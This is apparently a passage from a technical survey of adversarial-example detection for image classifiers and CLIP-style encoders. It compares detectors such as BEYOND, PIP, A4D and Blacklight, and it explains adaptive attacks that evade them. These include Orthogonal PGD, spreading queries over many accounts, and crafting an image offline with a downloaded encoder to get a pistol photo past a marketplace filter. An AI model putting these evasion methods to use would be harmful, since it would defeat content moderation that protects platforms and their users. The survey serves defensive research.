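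LID held up better on ALBEF and TCL, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.95, but fell to 0.32 for one combination of CLIP encoder and dataset. In some tests, LID detected the adaptive attack more easily than the ordinary one. For one attack on ALBEF, its AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.90. The adaptive attack probably worked badly there, since an attacker could have used the ordinary one instead, but the two tests also used different numbers of reference pictures, which may explain part of the difference. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect remains robust, but their k-NN results contradict this.

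### Comparing a picture with altered copies

Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi introduced in 2017, compares a model's prediction for a picture with its prediction for a simplified copy. One way to simplify a picture is to store each colour value in 8 levels instead of 256. All values from 96 to 127 become the same, so a change from 120 to 124 disappears, but a change from 120 to 128 does not. A clean picture usually gets about the same prediction either way, so the detector flags a picture if the two predictions differ a lot. The method requires only the model's outputs and some clean pictures for setting the threshold.

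BEYOND, the method of He and colleagues, makes 50 altered copies of each picture, for example by rotating it or changing its colours. It passes the picture and its copies through a second encoder that learned, without labels, to give altered copies of a picture similar features. This encoder also has a classification head for the task. BEYOND then makes two counts:

- the copies that the second encoder puts in the category that the target classifier gave the original
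- the copies whose features are similar enough to the original's

BEYOND flags the picture if either count is too low. Suppose the marketplace's filter labels a photograph of a pistol "prohibited", and the second encoder agrees on 47 of the 50 copies. After an attack, the filter labels the photograph "allowed". But rotation and colour changes disrupt the perturbation, so the second encoder labels only nine copies "allowed", and BEYOND flags the picture.

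BEYOND needs no adversarial examples and no access to the target's weights. To test it, He and colleagues set its thresholds to flag 5% of clean pictures and assumed attackers who knew the classifier but not the detector. Against attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255, it caught 83% to 93% of adversarial pictures on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack, and 61% to 90% on ImageNet. At the marketplace, a 5% false positive rate would mean about 5,000 false alarms a day.

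An attacker who knows about BEYOND has to change the labels of most copies, which takes a large perturbation, without moving the original's features too far from those of its copies. He and colleagues argue that these aims require conflicting changes to the image. The defense worked for small budgets. Against Orthogonal PGD, an attack designed to evade detectors, its robust accuracy was 88.38% at a budget of 0.01 (about two and a half brightness levels) but only 13.80% at 8/255.

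When He and colleagues combined BEYOND with a classifier trained on adversarial examples, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose to 94.50%. If the classifier gets 8% of clean pictures wrong, Tramèr's plausibility test gives a robust accuracy with rejection of at least 81%. That implies a classifier with at least 81% robust accuracy at 4/255, slightly better than the 79% of the best classifier he found at the time. A stronger attack might lower the 94.50% figure.

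A more recent defence for CLIP, *TTP* (2026), uses padding at test time to detect adversarial pictures before adapting the model to them.

### Asking an irrelevant question

A vision-language model that answers in free text has no fixed list of categories, so its predictions are harder to compare. In *PIP*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) give such a model the picture with an unrelated question, such as "Is there a clock?", and ignore the answer. They record the model's attention, a set of numbers that determine how much each part of the picture influences the first word of the answer. In one model this gave 1,024 numbers, one for each of 32 parts of the picture in each of 32 layers. A support vector machine, a simple classifier that here uses a flat boundary, then classifies the pattern as clean or adversarial.

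PIP needs access to the model's internal attention and one extra run of the model for each picture. Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained its classifier on 5,000 clean pictures and 5,000 versions altered with PGD at 8/255. Each vision-language model needs its own detector because attention patterns differ between models.

On new pictures from the same collection, PIP caught 96.5% of adversarial pictures with a false positive rate of about 1%. It caught 97.8% when the attack was Carlini–Wagner, which looks for a small change instead of using a fixed budget. On pictures from ImageNet, it caught 93.8% of the PGD examples, but the false positive rate rose to about 10%. Requiring an alarm on each of three different questions before flagging a picture reduced false positives to 5.7% and detection to 90.3%.

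PIP caught 82.8% of adversarial pictures with perturbations of 4/255, but only 38.2% of those with smaller perturbations of 2/255. It caught at least 98% of a set of pictures that other researchers had made for black-box attacks on commercial chatbots, with false positive rates between 4% and 11%.

One test used an attacker who had only the model's image encoder, which is often CLIP or a close relative and easy to download. PIP caught all 1,000 adversarial pictures, with a reported false positive rate of 10%. Zhang, Xie and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the difference between this attack and the one used in training, but a false positive rate depends only on the detector and the clean pictures, and both were apparently the same as in the test with a 1% rate. The 10% may come from a different sample of clean pictures or a mistake in the table. When PIP used three questions and flagged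 a picture only if at least two indicated an attack, the false positive rate was about 1.2% for both attacks.

None of these tests involved an attacker who knew about the extra question. An attacker with the full model could try to fool it while keeping its attention pattern normal. The defender could choose questions at random, but the attacker could prepare for several questions at once.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also address vision-language models in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector*. They built a large collection of adversarial images for testing detectors, and their detection method relies on a single vector.

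### Comparing a picture with captions about tampering

CLIP can measure how well any caption fits a picture, including one about image quality. A4D, the detector of Krakover and colleagues, uses ten captions such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". It works in four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between each caption and each of 200 clean pictures.
2. Rescale the similarities so that every caption has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
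3. Find the first principal component, the weighted combination of the ten similarities that varies most among clean pictures.
4. Apply the same rescaling and weights to a new picture to get its score.

If there were only two captions, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 and rescaled similarities of 2 and 1, the score would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2.

A4D needs neither the target classifier nor any information about it. Krakover and colleagues call it zero-shot because it needs no training on adversarial examples, but such examples did influence its design. They chose the captions by their performance on a validation set. The choice of caption matters, since "A noisy image" hardly separated clean from adversarial pictures. They also compared ways of combining the similarities on a set that included several attacks. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so one cannot tell from clean pictures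 alone whether high or low scores are suspicious.

Averaged over seven attacks, AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.93 across four target classifiers. AUROC was at least 0.94 against the fast gradient sign method, PGD and AutoAttack, all with a budget of 8/255. Against Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, which both look for small changes, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.86. Krakover and colleagues found that these two attacks change pictures mainly along existing edges, while CLIP is sensitive to changes that resemble random noise. The smaller changes could also partly explain the lower AUROC.

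The detector takes about 9 milliseconds per picture on a consumer graphics card. Krakover and colleagues did not report a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate or test the detector against an attacker who knew the method. Such an attacker could download CLIP and keep the altered picture's similarity to the published captions within the normal range.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, also build a detector from CLIP. They add a small trainable network to the image encoder and learn the wording of two captions, "Clean" and "Adversarial", as lists of numbers instead of words. The detector is trained on 1,999 clean faces and 8,000 adversarial ones from eight attacks. They describe the method as anomaly detection, although an anomaly detector would learn only what clean pictures look like and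 flag anything else.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a detector on all eight attacks, and its accuracy was at least 99.8% on each. When they trained it only on the fast gradient sign method, its accuracy on the hardest of the other attacks was 94.47%. They do not report false positive rates or test the detector against an attacker who knew about it. They write that the clean faces came from the CelebA dataset and the attacked ones from a higher-quality version of it. If the two sets differed in resolution or compression, the detector could have learned that difference instead of the effects of the attacks.

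### Response profiles

Vashagh and Razavi-Far combine distance from clean data with stability in one detector. They also compare pictures with captions, but theirs describe ordinary content instead of tampering. The idea is that an attack on one category may disturb a picture's similarity to many unrelated captions. The detector builds its description of the picture, called a response profile, as follows:

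1. Prompt bank. It starts with 70 general captions in seven categories: animal, vehicle, person, food, object, scene and plant. These captions do not depend on the classifier's own categories.
2. Similarity vector. CLIP computes the similarity between the picture and each caption, which gives 70 numbers.
3. Category statistics. For each category, the detector calculates the total positive similarity, the mean, the spread and the maximum. It also measures how evenly the similarity is divided among the categories, and the gap between the top two.
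4. Prompt graph. The detector links each caption to the captions with the most similar text features, and checks whether linked captions have similar scores for the picture.
5. Deviation from clean data. In the two strongest categories, it calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance between the picture's similarities and those of clean pictures.
6. Stability. It makes three slightly altered copies of the picture, with changes such as a small shift, mild blur or different contrast, and measures how much the features and similarities change.
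7. Small classifier. A neural network with three hidden layers turns the resulting 43 numbers into a score.

The main measure in the fourth step is called graph energy:

energy = Σ Aᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)²

The sum covers each linked pair of captions once. Here sᵢ and sⱼ are their similarities to the picture, and Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link. With a weight of 1, a pair with similarities of 0.25 and 0.24 adds 0.0001 to the energy, while a pair with similarities of 0.25 and 0.15 adds 0.01. High energy means that the picture fits some captions much better than closely related ones. The detector also blends each similarity with the average of its neighbours and measures how much the whole set of similarities changes.

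Training the detector requires clean pictures, adversarial examples and the encoder, whose weights stay fixed. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three CLIP-style encoders on three datasets, with PGD budgets of about 8 to 10 brightness levels. When they trained a separate detector for each of five attacks, AUROC ranged from 0.91 to almost 1. A detector trained only on PGD reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.998 on the other four attacks, including one that bends the picture slightly instead of changing its colours directly.

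The paper reports detection at a fixed false positive rate for only one combination of encoder, dataset and attack. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector caught 92.85% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10. The category statistics alone caught 74.10%, and adding the stability measures raised this to 88.25%, the largest gain from any single addition.

A much simpler detector, which uses only the classifier's confidence (the highest probability it gives to any category), sometimes did better than the response profile. Lei and colleagues' defence also detects attacks by confidence. On one dataset with one encoder, the confidence score had a higher AUROC than the response profile for four of the five attacks. On another dataset, its AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.91, compared with at least 0.95 for the response profile, so the response profile is more consistent.

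The stability measures are also the slowest part of the detector, because the encoder has to process four pictures instead of one. The full detector takes about 29 milliseconds per picture on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 13 without the altered copies and 6 for GeoDetect's k-NN distance. For 100,000 pictures a day, that is about 49 minutes of computing for the full detector and 10 for k-NN distance, either of which most services could handle.

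In the adaptive tests, Vashagh and Razavi-Far tailored new adversarial examples to each detector. The response profile's average AUROC over three attacks was 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on STL-10, another set of everyday pictures. The four distance measures averaged between 0.65 and 0.75 under the same procedure. The response profile was therefore harder to evade, but on CIFAR-10 it still scored the clean picture as more suspicious than the adversarial one in about a fifth of pairs.

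Vashagh and Razavi-Far do not give the formula that the adaptive attack optimised or say how it balanced fooling the classifier against evading the detector. A badly chosen balance can make an attack look weak, as some of the LID results for GeoDetect suggest. They report only AUROC for these tests, not the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate.

### What the detectors need and how researchers tested them

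The detectors differ in the data and access they require, and their published results are hard to compare because only some papers fix a false positive rate.

| Detector | Data for setting it up | Access to the target model | Result at a stated false positive rate | Result when the attacker knew the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDetect, k-NN distance | clean and adversarial | encoder features | 95% caught at 1.62% on ImageNet with one CLIP encoder | AUROC 0.50 to 0.74 |
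| BEYOND | clean, plus a second encoder with a trained head | predictions only | 61% to 93% caught at 5% | robust accuracy 13.80% at 8/255 |
| PIP | clean and adversarial | internal attention | 96.5% caught at about 1% on familiar data | not tested |
| A4D | 200 clean pictures, plus adversarial ones during design | none | not given | not tested |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | clean and adversarial | none | not given | not tested |
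| Response profile | clean and adversarial | encoder features | 92.85% caught at 5% in one test | average AUROC 0.79 and 0.84 on two datasets |

All three detectors tested against an informed attacker did much worse than in their ordinary tests. The other three might do better against such an attacker, but their results give no reason to expect it, because the attackers in their tests did not try to evade them.

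### One detector for several downstream models

A detector that examines only a frozen encoder's features can protect every downstream model that uses the encoder. It needs no information about what those models' heads do, and it can reuse features that the system has already computed. Vashagh and Razavi-Far found that on CIFAR-10, computing the k-NN distance took only 0.13 milliseconds longer per image than reading the classifier's confidence. A provider could publish such a detector with its encoder.

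Each organisation would still have to adjust the detector to its own images. The features of product photographs differ from those of street scenes or medical scans, so a threshold that suits one may cause many false alarms on another. PIP's false positive rate rose about tenfold when Zhang, Xie and colleagues moved it from one photograph collection to another. Fine-tuning the encoder also changes its features, so an organisation that does this would have to recalculate the statistics for clean images or run the original encoder alongside its own.

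Attackers can use the same features. The seller who downloads the marketplace's encoder can compute how changing her photograph affects its k-NN or Mahalanobis distance, and use this to design her attack. The marketplace can keep its reference pictures secret, but adaptive tests by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues suggest that this helps little. Their attacker used substitute reference pictures and still reduced the AUROC of k-NN distance from about 1 to 0.60 in one test on CLIP.

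Not knowing the head may be a bigger disadvantage for the attacker. If she has only the encoder, she usually pushes the features as far as possible, and large movements are the easiest for a distance detector to detect. If she keeps the features closer to the clean data, she is more likely to evade the detector but less likely to cause the head to make an error. How much this helps the defender is unclear, because the main tests of these detectors neither used the universal perturbations of Ban and Dong or Zhou and colleagues nor compared attackers with and without knowledge of a trained head.

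## Detectors that watch a series of queries

An attacker who does not know a service's head can learn about it by uploading pictures and observing the answers. Each picture may look harmless by itself, but the attack takes thousands of them, many nearly identical, so a service that records past queries can detect the repetition. Researchers call this stateful detection because the result depends on past queries as well as the current one.

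### Why a search by trial and error repeats itself

Suppose the marketplace's filter returns only "allowed" or "prohibited", and the seller has no access to gradients. She has a photograph of a pistol, which the filter prohibits, and one of a teapot, which it allows. She uploads an even blend of the two. If the filter allows it, she tries a blend with more of the pistol. If not, she tries one with less. Each result halves the range of blends in which the filter's decision changes. After eight halvings, successive blends differ by less than one brightness level at every pixel.

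The blend still looks like a mixture, so she has to move it closer to the pistol while keeping the answer "allowed". To find a useful direction, she tries small random changes and compares the answers. This works only if the pictures are close together, because the answers to two very different pictures don't show which differences mattered. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) ran eight such attacks on an ImageNet classifier. Consecutive queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than pairs of ordinary pictures.

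### A record for each account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built the first detector of this kind. It keeps a separate record of each account's queries. A small neural network S turns every picture into 256 numbers, and its training keeps shifted, rotated or brightened copies of a picture close together. The detector flags a new picture x if

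(1/50) Σ ‖S(x) − S(xⱼ)‖ < τ

where the sum covers the 50 nearest pictures in the account's record. This is k-NN distance again, but here a low value is suspicious. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set τ so that the detector would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training pictures if they arrived in random order. After each detection it clears the account's record, and the service can close the account.

Both of the tested attacks eventually succeeded every time. The Boundary attack, which follows the border between two answers, needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections. The detector needs 50 stored pictures before it can flag the next one, so 288 is about the most detections that 14,720 queries could trigger. If the service closes an account at each detection, the attacker needs nearly 300 accounts to make one adversarial example.

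Chen, Carlini and Wagner also tested attackers who disguised each query while keeping the model's answer about the same. The most effective of these attacks succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections. For a service that charges $1.50 per 1,000 queries and stores each user's last 10,000, they estimated that avoiding detection altogether would raise the cost of one adversarial example from about $20 to $1,500.

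### A record for the whole service

Accounts can be cheap, and an attacker can continue the same search from a new one. Blacklight, the detector of Li, Shan and colleagues, therefore ignores accounts and compares each query with everything the service has recently received. It works in five steps:

1. Coarsen the picture. Blacklight adds a secret random offset to each colour value and sorts the results into groups 50 levels wide, which removes most small changes.
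2. Cut it into segments. It lays the values out in a line and takes every run of 20 consecutive values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 overlapping segments.
3. Hash each segment. A hash function turns the segment, together with a secret number called a salt, into a random-looking number that nobody can feasibly turn back into pixels.
4. Keep the 50 largest hashes. These form the picture's fingerprint.
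5. Compare fingerprints. Blacklight flags the picture if more than 25 of its hashes match those of a single stored picture.

Keeping the 50 largest hashes amounts to sampling segments at random, except that the same picture always gives the same sample. Suppose two pictures differ by one brightness level at every value. Each value then has about a 2% chance of falling into a different group, so a segment of 20 values stays the same with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Roughly 33 of the 50 hashes match, and Blacklight flags the second picture. If the pictures differ by eight levels instead, only one or two hashes match.

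Across four image tasks, Blacklight detected every attack, usually after two to eight queries, or 18 to 42 for the Boundary attack. It flagged 64% to 95% of the Boundary attack's queries and at least 96.8% of the queries in the other seven attacks. When the service refused to answer flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 attempts. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector flags fewer than 2% of an attacker's queries because it clears its record after each detection.

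A fingerprint of 50 hashes at 32 bytes each takes 1,600 bytes, so 100,000 fingerprints take about 160 megabytes. In the 2020 version of the Blacklight paper, lookup time stayed nearly constant as the record grew. The earlier detector scales badly if a service puts all its users' queries into one record. With a million small images stored, checking a new image took about 240 times as long as classifying it.

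Blacklight's false positive rate was below 0.1% on the test pictures for the four tasks. Li, Shan and colleagues also ran it on photographs from Flickr, 80,000 for each of 20 search terms, after removing exact duplicates. The false positive rate ranged from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". At 100,000 uploads a day, these rates would produce 30 to 1,010 false alarms daily.

### A search spread over accounts and services

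Suppose the seller's search needs 5,000 queries, and the marketplace stores fingerprints of its last 100,000 uploads, about one day's worth. She could spread the search over 50 accounts at the marketplace, or over five accounts at each of ten services built on the same encoder.

| Record | 50 accounts at one service | Five accounts at each of ten services |
|---|---|---|
| One account | 100 similar pictures | 100 similar pictures |
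| One service | 5,000 similar pictures among 100,000 | 500 similar pictures among 100,000 |
| All ten services pooled | 5,000 similar pictures among 1,000,000 | 5,000 similar pictures among 1,000,000 |

A service that records queries separately for each account might answer 50 queries and close the account at the 51st. An attacker who needs 5,000 answers to find an adversarial input would get only 2,500 from 50 accounts. With 100 accounts, she could stop at 50 queries in each and finish the search undetected.

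When the marketplace keeps one record for all accounts, using more accounts doesn't help her. If her search resembles the faster attacks in Blacklight's tests, the marketplace starts rejecting her pictures after about seven answers. She could wait for each picture to drop out of the record before sending the next, but at one query a day the search would take almost 14 years.

An attacker who uses ten services gets about 70 answers before all of them start rejecting her pictures. Even these may not help much, because services that share only an encoder can have heads that give different answers for the same picture. The answers are most useful if all ten services run the same filter.

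If the services pooled their fingerprints, they would see that the ten short series belong to one search and would link the 50 accounts. Once one service had detected her, the other nine could reject her pictures. She would get about seven answers instead of 70, but 70 is already far too few for her search. Pooling would help more if the services kept separate records for each account, or if she had adjusted her queries so that only a few of them matched.

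This pooled record is hypothetical. The detectors described here each use one service's own store. Sharing it would also have costs:

- Fingerprints from different services match only if the services use the same secret offsets and salt. A leak at any one of them would expose all ten.
- A service with the shared secrets could fingerprint any photograph it holds and check whether someone had uploaded a near copy elsewhere. Hashes conceal a picture's contents but do not prevent this test. If the record includes account names and times, it could reveal a person's activity across services.
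- Honest sellers often list the same item on several sites. A pooled record would flag their photographs unless it made an exception for copies, and a seller may resize or recompress a picture for each site.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner warn that keeping users' queries longer than necessary is a privacy risk. For services that already compare queries across all their own accounts, the gain from pooling queries with other services looks too small to justify that risk.

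### Attackers who adjust their queries

Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against attackers who added noise to their queries or transformed them, and it still detected every attack that succeeded. Later evaluations were less favourable. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who uses the service's rejections to learn how different her queries have to be to avoid detection.

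A lower matching threshold would catch more of these queries but, as usual, would also produce more false positives. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of such detectors. The trade-off can be severe for security cameras, which produce long runs of nearly identical pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports two tests of Blacklight, each on 100 sequences of camera stills. Blacklight flagged all 100 sequences in one test and 96 in the other. Settings that eliminated these false alarms also reduced the share of attacks it detected from 100% to between 41% and 53%.

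Their own detector adds a second check. It first looks for similar pictures with a looser and more random comparison than Blacklight's. Once it has found at least 15, it examines the probability that the model gave each of them for the category of the first picture. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so these probabilities tend to drift. Lee and colleagues expect no such pattern in ordinary stills. They measure the drift with the Ljung–Box test:

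Q = n(n + 2) Σ ρₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of pictures and ρₖ is the correlation between probabilities k places apart. If a series had 15 pictures and the test considered only neighbouring values, a correlation of 0.6 would give a Q of 6.6. Unrelated values would produce a Q that high only about 1% of the time, which is below the detector's threshold of 2.5%, so the detector would flag the series. With a correlation of 0.3, that chance would be about 20%, and the detector would not flag the series.

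The detector flagged all the attack sequences and none of the camera sequences. But it needed 20 to 45 queries on average, so an attacker gets more answers before detection than with Blacklight. The camera result may depend on the scene. If a ship sails slowly towards a camera, the probability of "ship" could drift without any attack.

Lee and colleagues also tested the attack of Feng, Hooda and colleagues on 20 pictures each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Against Blacklight, two versions of the attack succeeded on 35% and 55% of the ImageNet pictures and on none of the CIFAR-10 pictures. Neither version succeeded against the new detector's similarity check within 50,000 queries. This result is encouraging, but the test was small, and the attackers did not try to hide the drift in the model's answers.

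*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed another successor to Blacklight. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) found further weaknesses, using an attack that substantially lowered detection rates for several detectors. Randomly cropping and resizing each input reduced the attack's success by up to 26.5%.

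### One picture prepared offline

All these detectors need a series of queries, and an attacker who has the encoder may not have to send a series. The seller can download the encoder, compute her change on her own computer and upload a single picture, which leaves the marketplace with nothing to compare it with. Even if she had once uploaded the original, a change of eight levels would leave too few matching hashes to link the two pictures.

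Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that their method by definition cannot detect such attacks, and they assume that the service keeps its model secret. A marketplace that builds on a published encoder has already lost part of that secrecy. Blacklight has the same limitation. In one simulation, Li, Shan and colleagues gave the attacker perfect gradients but made her send every intermediate picture to the service. PGD then needed about three queries, and Blacklight detected 81% of the attacks. An attacker with the encoder can keep those intermediate pictures on her own computer, so Blacklight would not receive them.

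Universal perturbations are also hard for these detectors to catch, because photographs of 100 different items still differ from one another after the seller adds the same faint pattern to each. A visible patch covering 3% of each picture would account for only about 3% of the segments, or one or two matching hashes out of 50.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest combining their detector with a classifier trained on adversarial examples from several other models. On CIFAR-10, this cut the error rate under a transferred one-step attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the error rate on unaltered images from 7.8% to 14.6%. They generated the transferred examples using a separately trained model, so the test does not cover an attacker who has the target's encoder.

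### Threats that remain within reach

Query records are still useful when the attacker cannot get the model, for instance because the provider offers its encoder only as an online service. They can also help after an offline attack fails. A seller who guessed the wrong encoder, or whose target has changed a lot through fine-tuning, may have to use queries to adjust her picture until it works. The series may be short, because she starts from the picture she prepared offline.

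Li, Shan and colleagues simulated shorter searches by keeping only an evenly spaced sample of each attack's queries. With 50 queries left, Blacklight detected 89% of Boundary attacks and every attack of the other four types. With ten left, detection ranged from 31% to 100%. These attackers did not adjust their queries to avoid detection, so Blacklight would probably detect fewer attacks by someone who did.

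Similar detectors may also catch adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker makes someone else's model perform a different task, for example by surrounding each input with a specially computed frame. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) proposes using the detector of Chen, Carlini and Wagner for this because a black-box attacker needs many similar queries to compute the frame.

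These detectors can also look for attempts to copy a secret model by collecting its answers. An attacker who succeeds in copying the model can prepare adversarial examples offline. PRADA, an earlier system for detecting such attempts, checks whether the distances between an account's queries have an unusual distribution. Like other detectors that treat accounts separately, it can miss an attacker who uses many accounts.

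## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

A seller who prepares a picture offline leaves no series of queries to find, so the marketplace needs a detector that can judge a single picture on its own. How well it works depends heavily on whether the seller knows about it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to defeat it. Such attacks have repeatedly defeated detectors that looked nearly perfect in ordinary tests.

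### Three levels of knowledge

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner test detectors under three conditions:

- Unaware. The attacker makes adversarial examples against the classifier and does not know that there is a detector.
- Knows the design. The attacker knows how the detector works and how its owner trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. She can train a substitute on similar data, attack that, and hope that the result transfers.
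- Knows the parameters. The attacker has the trained detector itself and can compute how any change to a picture affects its score.

A detector that fails against the unaware attacker needs no further testing, because a better-informed attacker could use the same pictures. A detector that withstands an attacker who has its parameters will also withstand one who knows only its design. Testing against an attacker who knows only the design is therefore worthwhile only if the detector catches the unaware attacker but misses the fully informed one.

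These conditions describe what an attacker knows about the detector, which is separate from what they know about the classifier. With a shared encoder, a seller might know every detail of the provider's published detector without knowing the marketplace's classifier head.

### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

To get a pistol past the marketplace, the altered photograph has to satisfy three conditions at once:

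f(x + δ) ≠ y,  s(x + δ) ≤ τ  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

An attack succeeds only if the same picture fools the classifier, keeps the detector's score at or below its threshold, and stays within the budget for changes. Measuring the first two separately shows very little, because the seller can usually evade the detector by leaving her photograph unchanged, and she can fool the classifier with PGD.

As with AutoAttack's examples, a near-perfect AUROC against an unaware attacker may show only that the attacker did not try to lower the detector's score. Suppose clean photographs score between 0 and 4, and every PGD example scores between 8 and 10. AUROC is then 1, but there may be other pictures within the budget that fool the classifier and score 3, and an informed attacker looks for those.

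Searching for a picture that both fools the classifier and evades the detector is hard, and a tester who does it badly will overrate the detector. The usual approach is to optimize a weighted sum of the two goals. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) describes how this goes wrong. If the detector gets too much weight, the search lowers the detector's score far below the threshold but leaves the classifier's answer correct. If it gets too little, the picture fools the classifier but is caught by the detector. The attack fails in both cases, even though a picture that met both goals may have existed. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste. Their own attacks avoid it by working, at each step, on whichever goal the picture does not yet meet. One of them, Orthogonal PGD, defeated BEYOND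 on most pictures at 8/255.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. They looked for the smallest changes that worked, rather than fixing a budget, and measured their average ℓ2 size. A detector was of some use if it forced the attacker to make much larger changes, even if every attack succeeded. In the table, "larger" means larger than the change needed without the detector.

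| What the detector examines | Unaware attacker | Attacker who knows the design | Attacker who knows the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture, with an extra "adversarial" category in the classifier | 98.5% caught on MNIST | 98% succeed, changes 4% larger | all succeed, changes 10% larger |
| The picture, with a separate network | 98% caught on MNIST | same as above | all succeed, changes 13% larger |
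| The classifier's inner layers, with a separate network | 81% caught at 28% false positives on CIFAR-10 | 84% succeed on MNIST, or 98% with larger changes | evaded, changes 34% larger |
| The picture's less important components | works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | not tested | evaded |
| Only the picture's main components, which the classifier uses alone | not tested | not tested | easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
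| Components of the inner layers | 62% caught at 37% false positives on MNIST | not needed | not needed |
| Statistics of a whole set of pictures | no difference found | not needed | not needed |
| Density of clean features nearby | works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | succeeds with the same size of change as full knowledge | evaded, changes 86% larger on MNIST |
| Stability when parts of the network switch off at random | 75% caught on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 90% succeed on MNIST, or 98% with changes 15% larger | 98% succeed, changes 80% larger on MNIST and about five times as large on CIFAR-10 |
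| Prediction after blurring | blurring corrects 80% of weak examples | not tested | evaded, changes no larger |

Six of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested did much worse than originally reported, even when the attacker didn't know about them. The original tests had often used weak attacks. For example, the detector network that reads the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of examples from simple attacks but had trouble with the stronger method that Carlini and Wagner used. An attacker with full knowledge of the detectors could evade all ten on CIFAR-10 with changes too small to notice.

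Several properties thought to distinguish adversarial examples were in fact specific to the dataset or to a particular attack. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that adversarial digits have unusual values on the less important principal components, the patterns along which ordinary images hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the black border around MNIST digits, where pixels in clean images are almost always exactly zero and ordinary attacks change them slightly. An attacker can leave the border unchanged, and there was no such difference on CIFAR-10.

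Low density was not a reliable sign of an adversarial picture either. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial pictures lay in a denser region than the originals they came from, whereas Feinman and colleagues had argued that adversarial pictures lie where clean features are sparse. GeoDetect later applied a density measure based on their idea to vision-language encoders.

Feinman and colleagues' other detector, which measures sensitivity to randomness, held up best. It runs the classifier many times, each time with some units switched off at random, and flags pictures whose predictions vary. It still caught 60% of the pictures from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They then changed what the attack optimised, and it succeeded 98% of the time. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, its changes to CIFAR-10 pictures had an average ℓ2 size of 1.1. That is about five brightness levels per colour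 value, which a person would still not notice. Testing with only the first attack would have made the detector seem mostly effective.

### Later re-tests of published defences

Few researchers tested their own defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether this had made the newer defences more reliable, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen from leading machine-learning conferences, several of them detectors. They defeated all thirteen at least in part, and researchers from twelve of the original papers confirmed the results. The original adaptive tests had mostly reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence, without tailoring it to the new one.

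One of the thirteen was the noise-based detector of Roth and colleagues, which later passed Tramèr's plausibility test. Roth and colleagues claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the standard attacks produce extreme pictures. PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident in the wrong answer, while the Carlini–Wagner attack stops so close to the decision boundary that a little noise changes the answer. The detector caught both kinds. When they looked for adversarial pictures with ordinary confidence and ordinary stability, the detector caught none of them, so it flagged clean pictures more often than adversarial ones.

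Another detector, by Hu and colleagues, checked both an image's stability under noise and the number of steps a new attack on it would take. Hu and colleagues had tested it with an adaptive attack that optimized four objectives at once. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one objective had dominated the others. A simpler search reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without ever triggering the detector.

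Yin and colleagues' defence, which trains a separate detector for each category on adversarial examples, was weakened but not completely broken. Tramèr and colleagues at first thought it would withstand their attacks, but Yin and colleagues' own test had raised the scores of all the detectors when only one mattered. At a 5% false positive rate, correcting this lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11% for one version and from 55% to 37% for another. Longer attacks and more restarts lowered it by only one more point, which is some evidence that the new figures are close to the defence's true robustness.

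In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues re-tested four detectors that nobody had yet broken. They counted an attack as successful only if it made the model assign the image to a particular wrong category and the detector, set to flag 5% of clean images, failed to flag it.

| What the detector looks for | Success the inventors reported | Success in the re-test at 0.01 (about 2.5 brightness levels) | Success in the re-test at 8/255 |
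|---|---|---|---|
| A decoy weakness that the defender planted during training | 2% | 100% | 100% |
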